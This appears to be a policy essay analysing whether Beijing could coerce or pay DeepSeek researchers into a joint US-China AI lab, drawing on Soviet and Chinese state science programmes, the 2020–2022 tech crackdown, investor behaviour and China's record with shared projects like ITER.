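The options may not be the only reason researchers have stayed. Investors reportedly had to promise not to recruit DeepSeek's staff or encourage them to start rival companies, according to GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026). Researchers had been leaving for Tencent, which is one of those investors, so the promise would stop it from recruiting more of them. Even before the funding, the Financial Times' sources thought that most staff were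 committed to Liang's way of working and that only a small number had left.

Researchers at other Chinese labs have been leaving to start companies. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, founded an AI company in Shanghai in 2026. Senior people from Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot did the same. A headhunter told PEdaily that some senior employees at big companies quietly ask investors what they would be worth before deciding whether to resign.

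Beijing could close off many of these alternatives by telling Chinese companies and investors not to deal with anyone who left the joint project. A researcher would then have little to gain by resigning. But keeping her there wouldn't make her work hard, and she might be angrier than before. If the project also made her DeepSeek stock options worth less, she would lose what had been her main reason to stay.

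### Scientists who have worked under state command

Some scientists have done excellent work under far harsher conditions. In the late 1930s, Stalin's secret police arrested many of the Soviet Union's best engineers and later put some of them to work in prison laboratories, known as *sharashkas*. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his fellow prisoners developed the Tu-2 bomber, which first flew in January 1941. Another prisoner, Vladimir Petlyakov, led the design of the Pe-2, and Soviet factories built more than 11,000. Sergei Korolev, who had been in a Siberian gold-mining camp, worked in two prison bureaus and later led the team that launched Sputnik.

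These men had strong reasons to make their designs work. A prison laboratory was much better than a camp, and success could bring freedom. The authorities released Petlyakov in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941. Germany's invasion also gave prisoners who hated Stalin a reason to want Soviet bombers to fly.

Even so, imprisoned researchers could hold things back. Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who worked on secure telephones in a prison laboratory near Moscow, wrote a novel about the laboratory, *In the First Circle*. One of its engineers solves the central design problem, burns the drawing so that no one can recover the design without him, and offers to recreate it in return for his release. The scene is fiction, but Solzhenitsyn knew how such laboratories worked.

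China's example is more encouraging for Beijing. Under the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" programme, China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, and put a satellite into orbit in April 1970. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its advisers in 1960, so Chinese scientists did much of this alone, in a poor country and partly during the Cultural Revolution.

Many of the scientists who worked on China's bomb believed in what they were doing. The physicist Deng Jiaxian sailed home within weeks of finishing his doctorate at Purdue University in 1950, and later spent decades working on nuclear weapons in secret. Wang Ganchang, already a distinguished physicist, worked under a false name for 17 years. The state told these scientists where to live and what to work on, but most of them wanted China to have the bomb. Political coercion hurt the programme when it was most violent.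 In 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, an expert on missile materials, and Premier Zhou Enlai ordered a list of scientists to protect.

Good work would be harder to command from a frontier AI lab than from these programmes. A bomber has to reach a certain speed and carry a certain load, so officials could tell whether the prisoners had succeeded. Nobody can specify the best possible AI model in advance. If a joint lab's model were 10% worse than it could have been, officials might have no better model to compare it with.

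Tupolev's prisoners were also building a kind of machine that already existed, and American tests had shown that atomic and hydrogen bombs were possible. Knowing this prevented much wasted effort but left plenty to discover. Chinese physicists had to work out a practical hydrogen bomb design largely for themselves, so state programmes can produce original ideas. A Chinese lab trying to match a published American model would be in a similar position to those physicists, but a joint lab would be trying to go beyond what either country had done.

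The other big difference is that AI researchers have outside offers. Tupolev's alternative was a prison camp, and a Chinese weapons physicist in 1964 had no private company to join. A leading DeepSeek researcher could probably raise money for a start-up within weeks. She might also feel less patriotic about a joint project than Deng felt about the bomb. China built the bomb partly to protect itself from the United States, but in a joint lab she would have to teach Americans what she knows.

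### How much would it cost to win researchers over?

Being under orders might not harm researchers' work very much. A joint lab could be the most exciting place in the world to do AI research, with top colleagues from both countries and more chips than DeepSeek has ever had. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* explains that DeepSeek's staff can pursue their own projects as long as compute is available. More chips would give many of them more chances to try their own ideas.

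Researchers' pay is also small compared with a frontier lab's other costs. Offering $20 million to each of the 31 people who appear on all seven DeepSeek papers would cost the two governments $620 million, about 3% of what DeepSeek raised from outside investors in 2026. Some of the 31 have left the company, and some may already have options worth more than $20 million, but even several times that total would be small compared with the cost of the chips.

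How the project paid people would matter as much as how much it paid them. If researchers got a large bonus when the joint model beat every other model, the engineer in Singapore would have a reason to mention the setting she suspected. In a team of hundreds, some people would still let others do the work. But a bonus would reward her for sharing something officials didn't know she had, which an order can't do.

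DeepMind's history suggests that access to compute can keep a lab cooperating for a long time, even if the relationship is unhappy. Google bought the London lab in 2014. ChinaTalk, drawing on a biography of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, describes how Google's Larry Page told him he could spend the prime of his career gathering resources like Google's, or use Google's and start the real work immediately. Hassabis sold the lab, later complained of being treated like just another employee, and resigned in August 2026. During those twelve years, his lab did some of the most important research in AI. However, Hassabis had agreed to the sale and could have left at any point.

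Beijing seems to understand that it can't simply order researchers to do good work. The Cairo Review points out that Chinese policy documents heavily emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between companies and research institutes.

Researchers' willingness might also soon matter much less, because AI agents are taking over some of their work. The Cairo Review cites a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic said models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help.

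An agent monitoring the training run in Singapore might find the faulty setting without help, or test hundreds of settings until the errors stopped. Agents can also keep detailed records of what they try and the results. The more of a lab's work agents do, the more of its know-how ends up in files that a government could order the lab to copy.

But as long as people decide which experiments are worth running, a reluctant researcher can still do a lot of harm unnoticed. If she directs a hundred AI agents towards her second-best idea, she wastes far more compute than she could alone. The agents also need compute themselves, and Chinese labs have little to spare.

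If AI agents take over most of a lab's work except choosing research directions, though, Beijing might need the willing cooperation of only the few dozen people who make those choices. They would be easier to win over than several hundred people, but each of them would have more bargaining power.

### American researchers could refuse too

Washington would have the same difficulty with its own labs, and American staff have shown that they can act together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Anthropic itself refused the Pentagon's terms, and some of its staff might object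 just as strongly to working with a Chinese lab, whatever their managers had agreed.

Researchers at American labs can resign easily, and California, where most of the big labs are, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Chinese law gives employees a fairly similar freedom. They can usually resign with 30 days' notice, although a company can pay senior staff to stay away from competitors for up to two years. But a researcher whom the party leadership had assigned to a joint lab would find it much harder to leave, especially if officials could stop her from travelling or warn other companies not to hire her.

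Beijing could therefore keep more of its original team than Washington could. An American researcher who objected would probably quit, and the project could look for a replacement. But a Chinese researcher who objected might stay for years without contributing much, and neither government would know it needed to replace her.

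## What would open coercion cost Beijing?

If Beijing openly forced DeepSeek into a joint project, much of the damage would probably occur outside DeepSeek, because other founders and investors would wonder whether they were next. China's 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies had a similar effect, though probably a smaller one than people often suggest. In 2026, investors put record sums into Chinese AI even after the Manus order. The risk of such damage probably wouldn't stop Beijing if its leaders badly wanted a joint project, but it gives them a good reason to pay a lab to join instead.

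### The crackdown

In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. In early November the authorities suspended the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Ant had expected to raise a record $37 billion. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba $2.75 billion, about 4% of its annual domestic sales, for making merchants sell only on its platform.

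Other companies soon had similar trouble. Regulators fined Meituan 3.4 billion yuan and began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. They also destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry. Tencent cut its stake in the retailer JD.com from 17% to 2.3%, and ByteDance closed its investment department.

Shareholders lost far more than the companies paid in fines. According to Reuters (2021), Alibaba's American shares had lost more than $400 billion in value by September 2021. That is about 145 times the company's fine. Zhao's *Regulating big tech in China* reports that an index of Chinese internet companies listed in the United States fell 52.2% between February 2021 and March 2022. These falls have other causes too, since share prices also respond to the economy and to relations with Washington.

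Zhao isolated the crackdown's effect better by looking at the days around 24 December 2020, when regulators opened their investigation of Alibaba. The company's shares fell about 15% relative to the market. A similar study on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) found a drop of 8.6% to 18.2%.

When American and European regulators opened cases against American platforms, share prices barely moved. Zhao thinks this is because Western cases take longer and their outcomes are less certain. Alibaba's investors apparently expected the Chinese authorities to act quickly and get their way. That speed and discretion would help Beijing contribute a lab, but they also make investors react strongly to the first sign of regulatory action.

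Zhao also found that a company's shares rose when an investigation into it ended, presumably because investors then knew the extent of the damage. But shares in other platforms with similar practices fell. If Beijing announced clear and final terms for DeepSeek, DeepSeek's investors might be relieved, while Moonshot's might take the announcement as a warning.

### Investment, start-ups and innovation

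The best study of the effect on new companies is *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues. It examines the antitrust rules for online platforms that China introduced in February 2021. The paper compares 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent and four other platforms were already strong, such as games and online travel, with 127 industries in which they were not. It measures how the gap between the two groups changed after the rules, so anything that affected both groups equally, as some effects of the pandemic did, does not affect the result.

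Relative to the other industries, the exposed ones received 22.66% fewer investments a month and gained 17.37% fewer new companies. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding, which founders use to try out an idea.

The raw numbers are less dramatic. An earlier draft of the study, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023), reported that the average exposed industry went from 3.43 investments a month to 3.08, a fall small enough to be chance. The average for the other industries rose from 3.84 to 5.18, which accounts for about four-fifths of the increase in the gap. Some investors may have moved their money from exposed industries to the others, which would make the study overstate the total loss. Beijing might have welcomed that shift, since it wanted less money in consumer apps and more in hardware.

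The draft's main sample left out 16 industries that the state favoured, but adding them back hardly changed the result. Removing education companies, which the tutoring ban had hit separately, also made little difference. A more serious problem is that comparing exposed industries with the others removes the effects of the pandemic, but would also remove the effects of any fear that spread equally to every industry. New company formation fell by about half in the exposed industries and a third in the others.

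Some of that fall probably reflects incomplete data. In *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* (Xu, 2024), the founder of IT Juzi, one of the two databases in the study, says that it is hard to record new companies promptly. She was disputing a widely repeated claim, based on IT Juzi's data, that the number of start-ups founded each year had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. Another data provider told Xu that 36% fewer companies received private equity investment in 2023 than in 2018, which is still a large drop.

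The crackdown was one of several shocks to venture investment, which peaked in 2021, when the campaign was well under way. By September 2024, start-ups had raised $26 billion that year, more than 82% below the peak, according to Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024). In between, economic growth fell from 8.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 amid pandemic lockdowns, big property developers ran into severe difficulty, and Washington restricted exports of advanced chips.

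Tension with the United States also cut off an important source of money. Chinese venture funds used to raise dollars from American universities and pension funds and profit when start-ups listed in New York. Observers cited in KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda* see the effort to separate the two economies as the biggest cause of the decline. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) found that independent Chinese funds invested less in industries more exposed to the trade war, which began before the crackdown.

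A rough calculation suggests that the effect Rong and colleagues measured explains only a small part of the collapse. Before the rules, the exposed industries received about 22% of the investments in their sample. Losing 22.66% of those would cut the total by about 5%. That estimate counts deals, while the 82% fall is in dollars, and it leaves out any general loss of confidence. Angela Zhang, who wrote a book on the crackdown, thinks the loss of confidence was severe. In Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she says the campaign had few if any benefits and seems to have entrenched the dominant companies.

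The most useful evidence on innovation predates the crackdown. In *Policy Uncertainty and Innovation*, Cong and Howell (2018) studied periods when the Chinese government suspended all new stock market listings. Companies already approved to list had to wait without knowing how long. They innovated less during the delay and for years after they listed, although nobody had accused them of anything. If officials delayed DeepSeek's planned Shanghai listing to pressure Liang Wenfeng, they might slow the research they wanted to contribute.

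### Why companies that Beijing leaves alone react

Venture investors make most of their money from a few big successes, which are also the companies a government is most likely to want. Suppose an investor puts the same amount into each of 20 AI start-ups, expecting 19 to fail and one to return 30 times what she put into it. She would get back 1.5 times her total investment. If she comes to believe there is a one in three chance that the state will take the successful company without paying, she can expect only to break even. She might then stop investing altogether, even though Beijing would have had no interest in the other 19.

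Founders can make a similar calculation. Rong and colleagues found that new companies in the exposed industries resembled the big platforms less than before, perhaps because founders wanted to avoid attention. Rong and colleagues also found little sign that investors had moved their money abroad. Founders do sometimes leave. Manus's founders moved the company to Singapore, though they may have wanted foreign customers and investors as much as distance from Beijing.

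If Beijing took over the best AI lab, it would become riskier to run the best lab. Moonshot's founder might decide to run a profitable company slightly behind the frontier, and a researcher leaving Alibaba might build an app instead of training a model. How much this matters to Beijing depends on the joint project. Under OpenSeek, China would still want strong labs at home in case the project failed. MAGIC would ban those labs' most advanced work anyway, so Beijing would lose much less by discouraging it.

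Beijing already accepts some of these costs for much less important goals. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) found that China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law significantly reduced venture investment, even though the state didn't take over any companies.

### Could Beijing do it quietly?

Quiet pressure does Beijing less harm because fewer people find out and change their plans. It also lets officials back down without embarrassment. Johnson (2023), in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, argues that the party controls companies mostly through internal discipline, party committees and other channels that are "largely invisible to foreign investors". If an official privately told Liang to lend ten engineers to a state lab, Moonshot's investors might never hear about it.

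However, such instructions often leak. Newspapers reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips and warned Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance about American investment. Nobody outside the government knows how many other instructions stayed private, though founders probably hear about more of them than journalists do.

A joint project would be almost impossible to keep secret. Congress would probably have to fund the American half, and colleagues would notice that the engineers had left. DeepSeek's investors would ask what had happened to the team they paid for. Beijing could secretly send Washington a copy of a model, but a model is only a small part of a lab.

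Beijing could more easily hide that it had forced DeepSeek to join. Liang could stand beside an official and say he was honoured to take part. Other founders would look at the terms, such as whether Liang kept his shares and whether his engineers could come home. If the terms were generous, Moonshot's founder might wonder why Beijing hadn't chosen him. But if DeepSeek received nothing and Liang disappeared from public view, as Ma did after the Ant decision, few people would believe he had volunteered.

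Compensation would therefore probably matter more than secrecy. The Chinese state could afford to give DeepSeek's outside investors all their money back. That might not satisfy people who expected a large profit, and it wouldn't restore Liang's freedom to run his company. Still, it would be a much better signal to other investors than taking the lab for nothing.

### Beijing's efforts to win founders back

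China's leaders have acted as though the crackdown had done harm. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they gave AI companies a "longer leash" (Lin 2026, *Forged in a Knife Fight*), with lighter rules and plenty of money from provincial governments.

On 17 February 2025, Xi Jinping met the heads of China's best-known private companies in Beijing. Speakers included the founders of Huawei, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. Liang was in the audience, as was Ma, more than four years after the Ant decision. Fortune (2025) reported that analysts called the meeting a "symbolic" end to the crackdown, though officials had stopped most of it years earlier. The state news agency Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) presented the meeting as encouragement for private business.

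The Private Economy Promotion Law followed on 30 April 2025 and took effect on 20 May. It directs governments at every level to treat private companies equally in areas such as funding, land and licences. It also emphasises legal procedure when the state expropriates a company or seizes its assets, according to Global Neighbours' *New Law Lays New Foundation for China's Private Sector*.

The Private Economy Promotion Law gives companies little recourse against an official who ignores it. NPC Observer's *China’s New Private Economy Promotion Law* (2025) recounts that Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, wrote that the first draft contained little new. The final version still lacked concrete ways to hold the government to its obligations. The legislative record in NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* lists the NDRC as one of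 the law's main drafters. Less than a year after the law took effect, the NDRC gave no reason when it ordered Meta and Manus to undo their deal.

The law might affect how Beijing took over a lab, since officials would have a reason to follow its procedures and pay compensation. But a founder deciding whether to start an AI company would learn more from how Beijing treated Manus and DeepSeek than from the law.

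Lin thinks founders with international plans learned from Manus that any period of freedom will eventually end. If he's right, Beijing has already lost some of the trust it gained in 2025, so forcing DeepSeek into a joint project would be less of a shock. It could also confirm fears that are only suspicions now.

### Did the Manus order frighten investors?

Blocking a company on 27 April 2026 does not seem to have badly frightened investors in Chinese AI start-ups. DeepSeek closed a record funding round less than two months later and raised about twice as much in October. Investors put more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) into Chinese AI in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). One fund manager said investors now sometimes felt like service providers to start-ups, which quoted them a price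 for signing within three days.

The half-year total includes almost four months before the order, but the boom continued afterwards. The financial journalist Liang (2026) reported in *头部创投机构展望2027年* that investment in AI and robotics had passed 400 billion yuan by the end of September. Investors put about 936 billion yuan into Chinese companies of all kinds over those nine months, 27.5% more than a year earlier. At a conference in Beijing in December, fund managers worried about volatile share prices but still favoured AI, though they would have had good reason not to criticise the government publicly.

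Most of the money in both rounds was private, so state money doesn't explain DeepSeek's success. Some private investors may have wanted to please Beijing by backing a national favourite, but they also had an obvious commercial reason to invest.

Government funds could be more important for younger companies. Chen and colleagues found that these funds kept investing in industries exposed to the trade war when independent funds pulled back. But founders are harder to replace than money. A study of 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, described in ECGI's *The hidden tradeoff in public venture capital*, found that government funds increased early-stage investment but seemed to reduce the number of new companies. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* also links these funds to fewer new companies, but to better ones and more private investment. Beijing might accept that tradeoff in AI,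 where a few excellent labs could be worth more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

Investors most likely tolerated the Manus order in 2026 because it did them little harm. The order stopped them from selling a start-up to an American company, but they could still list it in Hong Kong or Shanghai. Manus's earlier investors even profited from the reversal. An order that took away DeepSeek's best engineers would damage the company investors had put money into, so their calm about Manus is weak evidence of how they would react.

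A boom can also hide how much investment coercion deters. Venture investment peaked during the crackdown, and investors' fear may have mattered more later, when money was scarce. In 2026, investors who expected enormous profits from AI could worry about Beijing and still invest. Nobody can observe whether funding would have been even higher without the Manus order.

### The cost abroad

Open coercion could also drive away Chinese labs' foreign customers and partners. Johnson argues that the more closely Chinese companies follow Beijing's priorities, the more "suspect in foreign capitals" they become. Several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, before it had any state investor. If Beijing visibly took control of the company, foreign governments might extend such bans to private businesses. Moonshot and Zhipu could lose foreign customers and partners even if Beijing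 left them alone, because foreign officials might assume that it could take control of them too.

Partners in a joint project would have a more direct objection. The 1930 Forced Labour Convention, which China ratified in 2022, covers work that people do under threat of a penalty and have not volunteered for. The work of an engineer who would lose her passport or her career if she resigned might qualify, though lawyers would argue about it. Britain has also ratified the convention, and its ministers would find it awkward to fund a lab that depended on engineers in that position.

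American researchers might object too. Some would probably feel at least as strongly about working with a colleague who wasn't free to leave as Google's staff did about Project Maven. They might also stop trusting her and tell her less, because officials who could threaten her family in Hangzhou could make her report on her American colleagues. That distrust could damage a joint lab more than a protest would.

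These objections are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. American astronauts trained with Soviet cosmonauts for the Apollo–Soyuz mission in 1975, although the Soviet state tightly controlled its citizens' travel. Researchers who badly wanted to work in the best AI lab might avoid asking how their Chinese colleagues had got there. Beijing could reassure them by letting its engineers bring their families and resign without punishment. Beijing would risk little by doing this if the engineers wanted to be there, but many might leave if they didn't.

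### When would Beijing accept these costs?

Beijing is more likely to accept these costs when its leaders feel strong. The crackdown took place when the economy was recovering quickly from the first lockdowns and Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Since DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, confidence in China's AI has grown but the economy has been weak, which makes Beijing's choices harder to predict.

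This pattern complicates a joint project. If China fell far behind the United States in AI, it would have more to gain from sharing a lab with Americans, but its leaders would be more afraid of discouraging their own companies. They might then offer chips and money to DeepSeek before ordering it to join.

In a war, losing some future start-ups would matter much less to Beijing than defeat. Founders might also see wartime controls as exceptional and temporary. But wartime coercion would be more likely to produce a national project than a joint one, especially if the war was over Taiwan.

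A dangerous jump in AI capability could make both coercion and cooperation more attractive. In January 2026 Xi told officials that AI must not "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). The government's treatment of self-driving cars suggests it will accept commercial losses after a visible accident. Regulators slowed their approvals after a crash in March 2025 killed three students, even though carmakers were preparing to mass-produce more autonomous vehicles.

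Beijing's choice would also depend on how soon Chinese leaders expected the danger. Coercion would frighten founders out of creating start-ups, and China would feel that loss over five or ten years. If Xi believed that the next two years would decide who controlled the most powerful AI, or whether anyone could control it, he might accept that loss.

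## Would Beijing want to share control of a lab?

Beijing probably doesn't currently want to share control of its best AI lab with the United States. In 2026 it agreed to talk to Washington about AI risks, but it also founded its own AI organisation and drafted rules to keep more AI technology in China. In other fields, China has joined shared projects when it stood to gain technology and could keep its own programme running. A joint lab might meet both conditions. Washington could well be harder to persuade than Beijing.

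### What Beijing would have to accept

If DeepSeek merged with an American lab, copies of its weights would end up abroad. Beijing could probably accept this, since DeepSeek already publishes its weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to discuss subjects that Chinese chatbots avoid, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and published the result, but DeepSeek continued to release models. Chinese leaders might be more reluctant to share a model as good as Claude Mythos at finding software flaws, because the United States could use its copy against China.

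The party's content rules are a smaller obstacle than they seem. The government's review of a model before release doesn't cover later changes, according to Hajdari's *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). In the joint lab that Goldstein and Salib propose, the Chinese public would use only the Chinese version of the model, so the regulator could test that version and not the base model. Officials in Beijing would still have to let Chinese engineers help build a base model that might criticise the party.

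Beijing would find foreign staff and inspectors harder to accept. They would learn how many chips DeepSeek had, perhaps including some that American export rules forbid, and which problems its engineers couldn't solve. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, has argued that even talking to China helps Americans understand its vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Chinese security officials can read her remarks, and inspectors inside a lab would learn far more than diplomats do.

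Beijing would probably find shared decisions the hardest part to accept. If each government had a veto over large training runs, Washington could stop one of China's best teams from training a model. Without vetoes, Beijing could lose a vote on which models to train or when to release them. Forethought's design gives votes in proportion to investment, so the United States would usually have more votes than China.

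Beijing would also lose the freedom to reassign the lab in an emergency, for example to defend Chinese networks during a crisis over Taiwan. If the project took only DeepSeek, Beijing could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot instead, but not under MAGIC, which would ban all other advanced training.

### What Beijing did in 2026

Xi Jinping unveiled the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, but Beijing gives up very little control by belonging to it. Hajdari reports that the organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai and takes its staff from Chinese ministries. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, but no major Western democracy. A lab in which Americans had half the votes would be a much bigger concession.

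Beijing also objects to AI groups that leave it out. In November a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles in AI, according to Yicai. In September the ministry had told reporters that it wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing would therefore be unlikely to accept a junior place in the coalition of democracies that Forethought describes.

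Its talks with Washington have been modest so far. In May, President Trump and Xi agreed to new discussions on AI safety. Officials held the first of these in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). (The Biden administration had held a similar meeting with Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024.)

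Later in September, Xi made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House didn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments didn't agree to pool any models, staff or computing power.

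The next exchange was due in November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

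The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication about AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimum guardrails but hadn't defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions sharing a lab.

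Even supporters of cooperation have asked for much less than shared control of a lab. At a Brookings Institution event in October, the researcher Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", starting with limited information about worrying incidents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on problems such as testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. Both ideas appear in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), published by China Daily, a state newspaper with little reason to understate the prospects for cooperation.

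Meanwhile, Beijing was making it harder to take AI technology out of the country. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to offering it to foreigners through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

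These rules would barely affect the models that DeepSeek has already published. They would probably cover its unreleased models and private training methods, which an American partner would want most. But as export controls, the rules would still let Beijing approve a transfer to a joint lab in return for something, such as chips.

Beijing has also been keeping people in the country. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information. The reported exit ban on Manus's founders and the warnings about American investment fit the same pattern, as do most of China's measures over the last two years.

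China's open models are the big exception, and Xi praised open-source AI in Shanghai as a "historic opportunity". The two policies are fairly compatible. When DeepSeek publishes a model, foreigners get the finished product, but the team that can make the next one, which a joint lab would need, stays in Hangzhou.

### When China has shared control before

China has been a member of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, since its founding agreement in 2006. The other members are the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. China covers about 9% of the construction costs, mostly by making parts at home, and can use the know-how that all the members produce. It can't set the schedule alone, and the reactor is far from China. China accepted these terms because it would learn much more than by spending the same money alone.

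China didn't have to close or hand over anything to join ITER. It kept its own fusion programme, including a reactor in Hefei, and has since expanded it. Fusion power was also decades away from being useful, so no member could gain a sudden advantage by hiding a discovery. ITER is therefore an encouraging precedent for a joint AI lab that China could join while keeping its other labs, but not for one that would take its best team.

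China has also let foreign inspectors into nuclear sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries with recognised nuclear arsenals don't have to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. China volunteered for some in a 1988 agreement. In 2002 it became the first of these countries to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access.

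But Beijing kept a lot of control over these inspections. It chooses which sites to offer, all of them civilian, and the agency picks from that list. The agency has inspected only a few places, including an enrichment plant in Shaanxi province that uses Russian centrifuges. China probably accepted inspectors there partly in return for technology it wanted. In AI, it might let inspectors into a new joint data centre full of Nvidia chips but keep them out of Huawei's data centres.

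China has allowed more extensive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997. Inspectors have since made hundreds of visits, including to ordinary chemical plants. Beijing had little to lose by joining, because all members follow the same rules and China's security didn't depend on chemical weapons. It also stood to gain, because the convention requires Japan to destroy the chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

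Beijing has also given way under economic pressure. For years China refused to let American regulators inspect the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrets. Congress then threatened to remove those companies, including Alibaba, from American exchanges. In August 2022 Beijing agreed to inspections, and American officials spent several weeks that autumn going through audit files in Hong Kong. Chinese leaders will evidently let foreigners see more if the consequences of refusing are serious enough.

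China's leaders have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened in September 1996, two months after its last announced test, but never ratified it. During the negotiations it tried to make on-site inspections difficult to approve, and the final text requires 30 votes from the treaty's 51-member executive council. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty either, so China may be holding back as much to wait for Washington as to avoid inspections.

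China has also refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia. In August 2025 its foreign ministry called the idea neither reasonable nor realistic. China then had roughly 600 warheads, while the other two countries had several thousand each. In 2020 a senior Chinese diplomat, Fu Cong, said China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to the Chinese level, but he didn't expect that to happen.

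China joined ITER when it trailed other powers in fusion, but it refuses limits on warheads while it trails the United States and Russia, so being behind doesn't explain the difference. ITER helped China catch up, whereas a limit on warheads could keep it behind, and inspections might show the United States where China's small arsenal is weakest.

Beijing has more reason to want OpenSeek than MAGIC, even though it could impose MAGIC's training ban more easily than democracies could. OpenSeek would share American methods and compute with China. MAGIC would also give member states access to a common lab, but China would first have to stop its own advanced training. If the common lab then collapsed, American companies would restart with far more chips than Chinese ones.

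These precedents apply only partly to AI, which, unlike a warhead, can also help people write software or run a hospital. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI, according to China Daily. His reasons were that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data negotiators would need.

### Could Beijing be keener than Washington?

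The country that is behind usually has more to gain from a joint project. An American lab would bring stronger models and far more compute, and Chinese engineers would learn methods they might otherwise need years to work out. The Americans would learn something too, since DeepSeek has been very good at saving compute, but they would be giving up their lead and so have more to lose than China.

Suppose each country values having the best AI at 100 points, coming second at 20 and sharing a joint lab at 60. If China has a 25% chance of winning a race, racing is worth 40 points to China on average and 80 to the United States. Sharing would leave China 20 points better off and the United States 20 points worse off. Now suppose the race could also end in a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and that a joint lab would avoid it. Beijing should prefer sharing whatever the chance of disaster,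 but Washington should prefer it only if it thinks that chance is above 25%.

Space cooperation is an example of this imbalance. In 2007 a Chinese vice-minister said that China hoped to become a partner in the International Space Station, but it never became one. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with the Chinese government without special permission, and China built its own station.

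American officials are similarly wary of sharing AI. After the September summit Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. At the Shenzhen meeting Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

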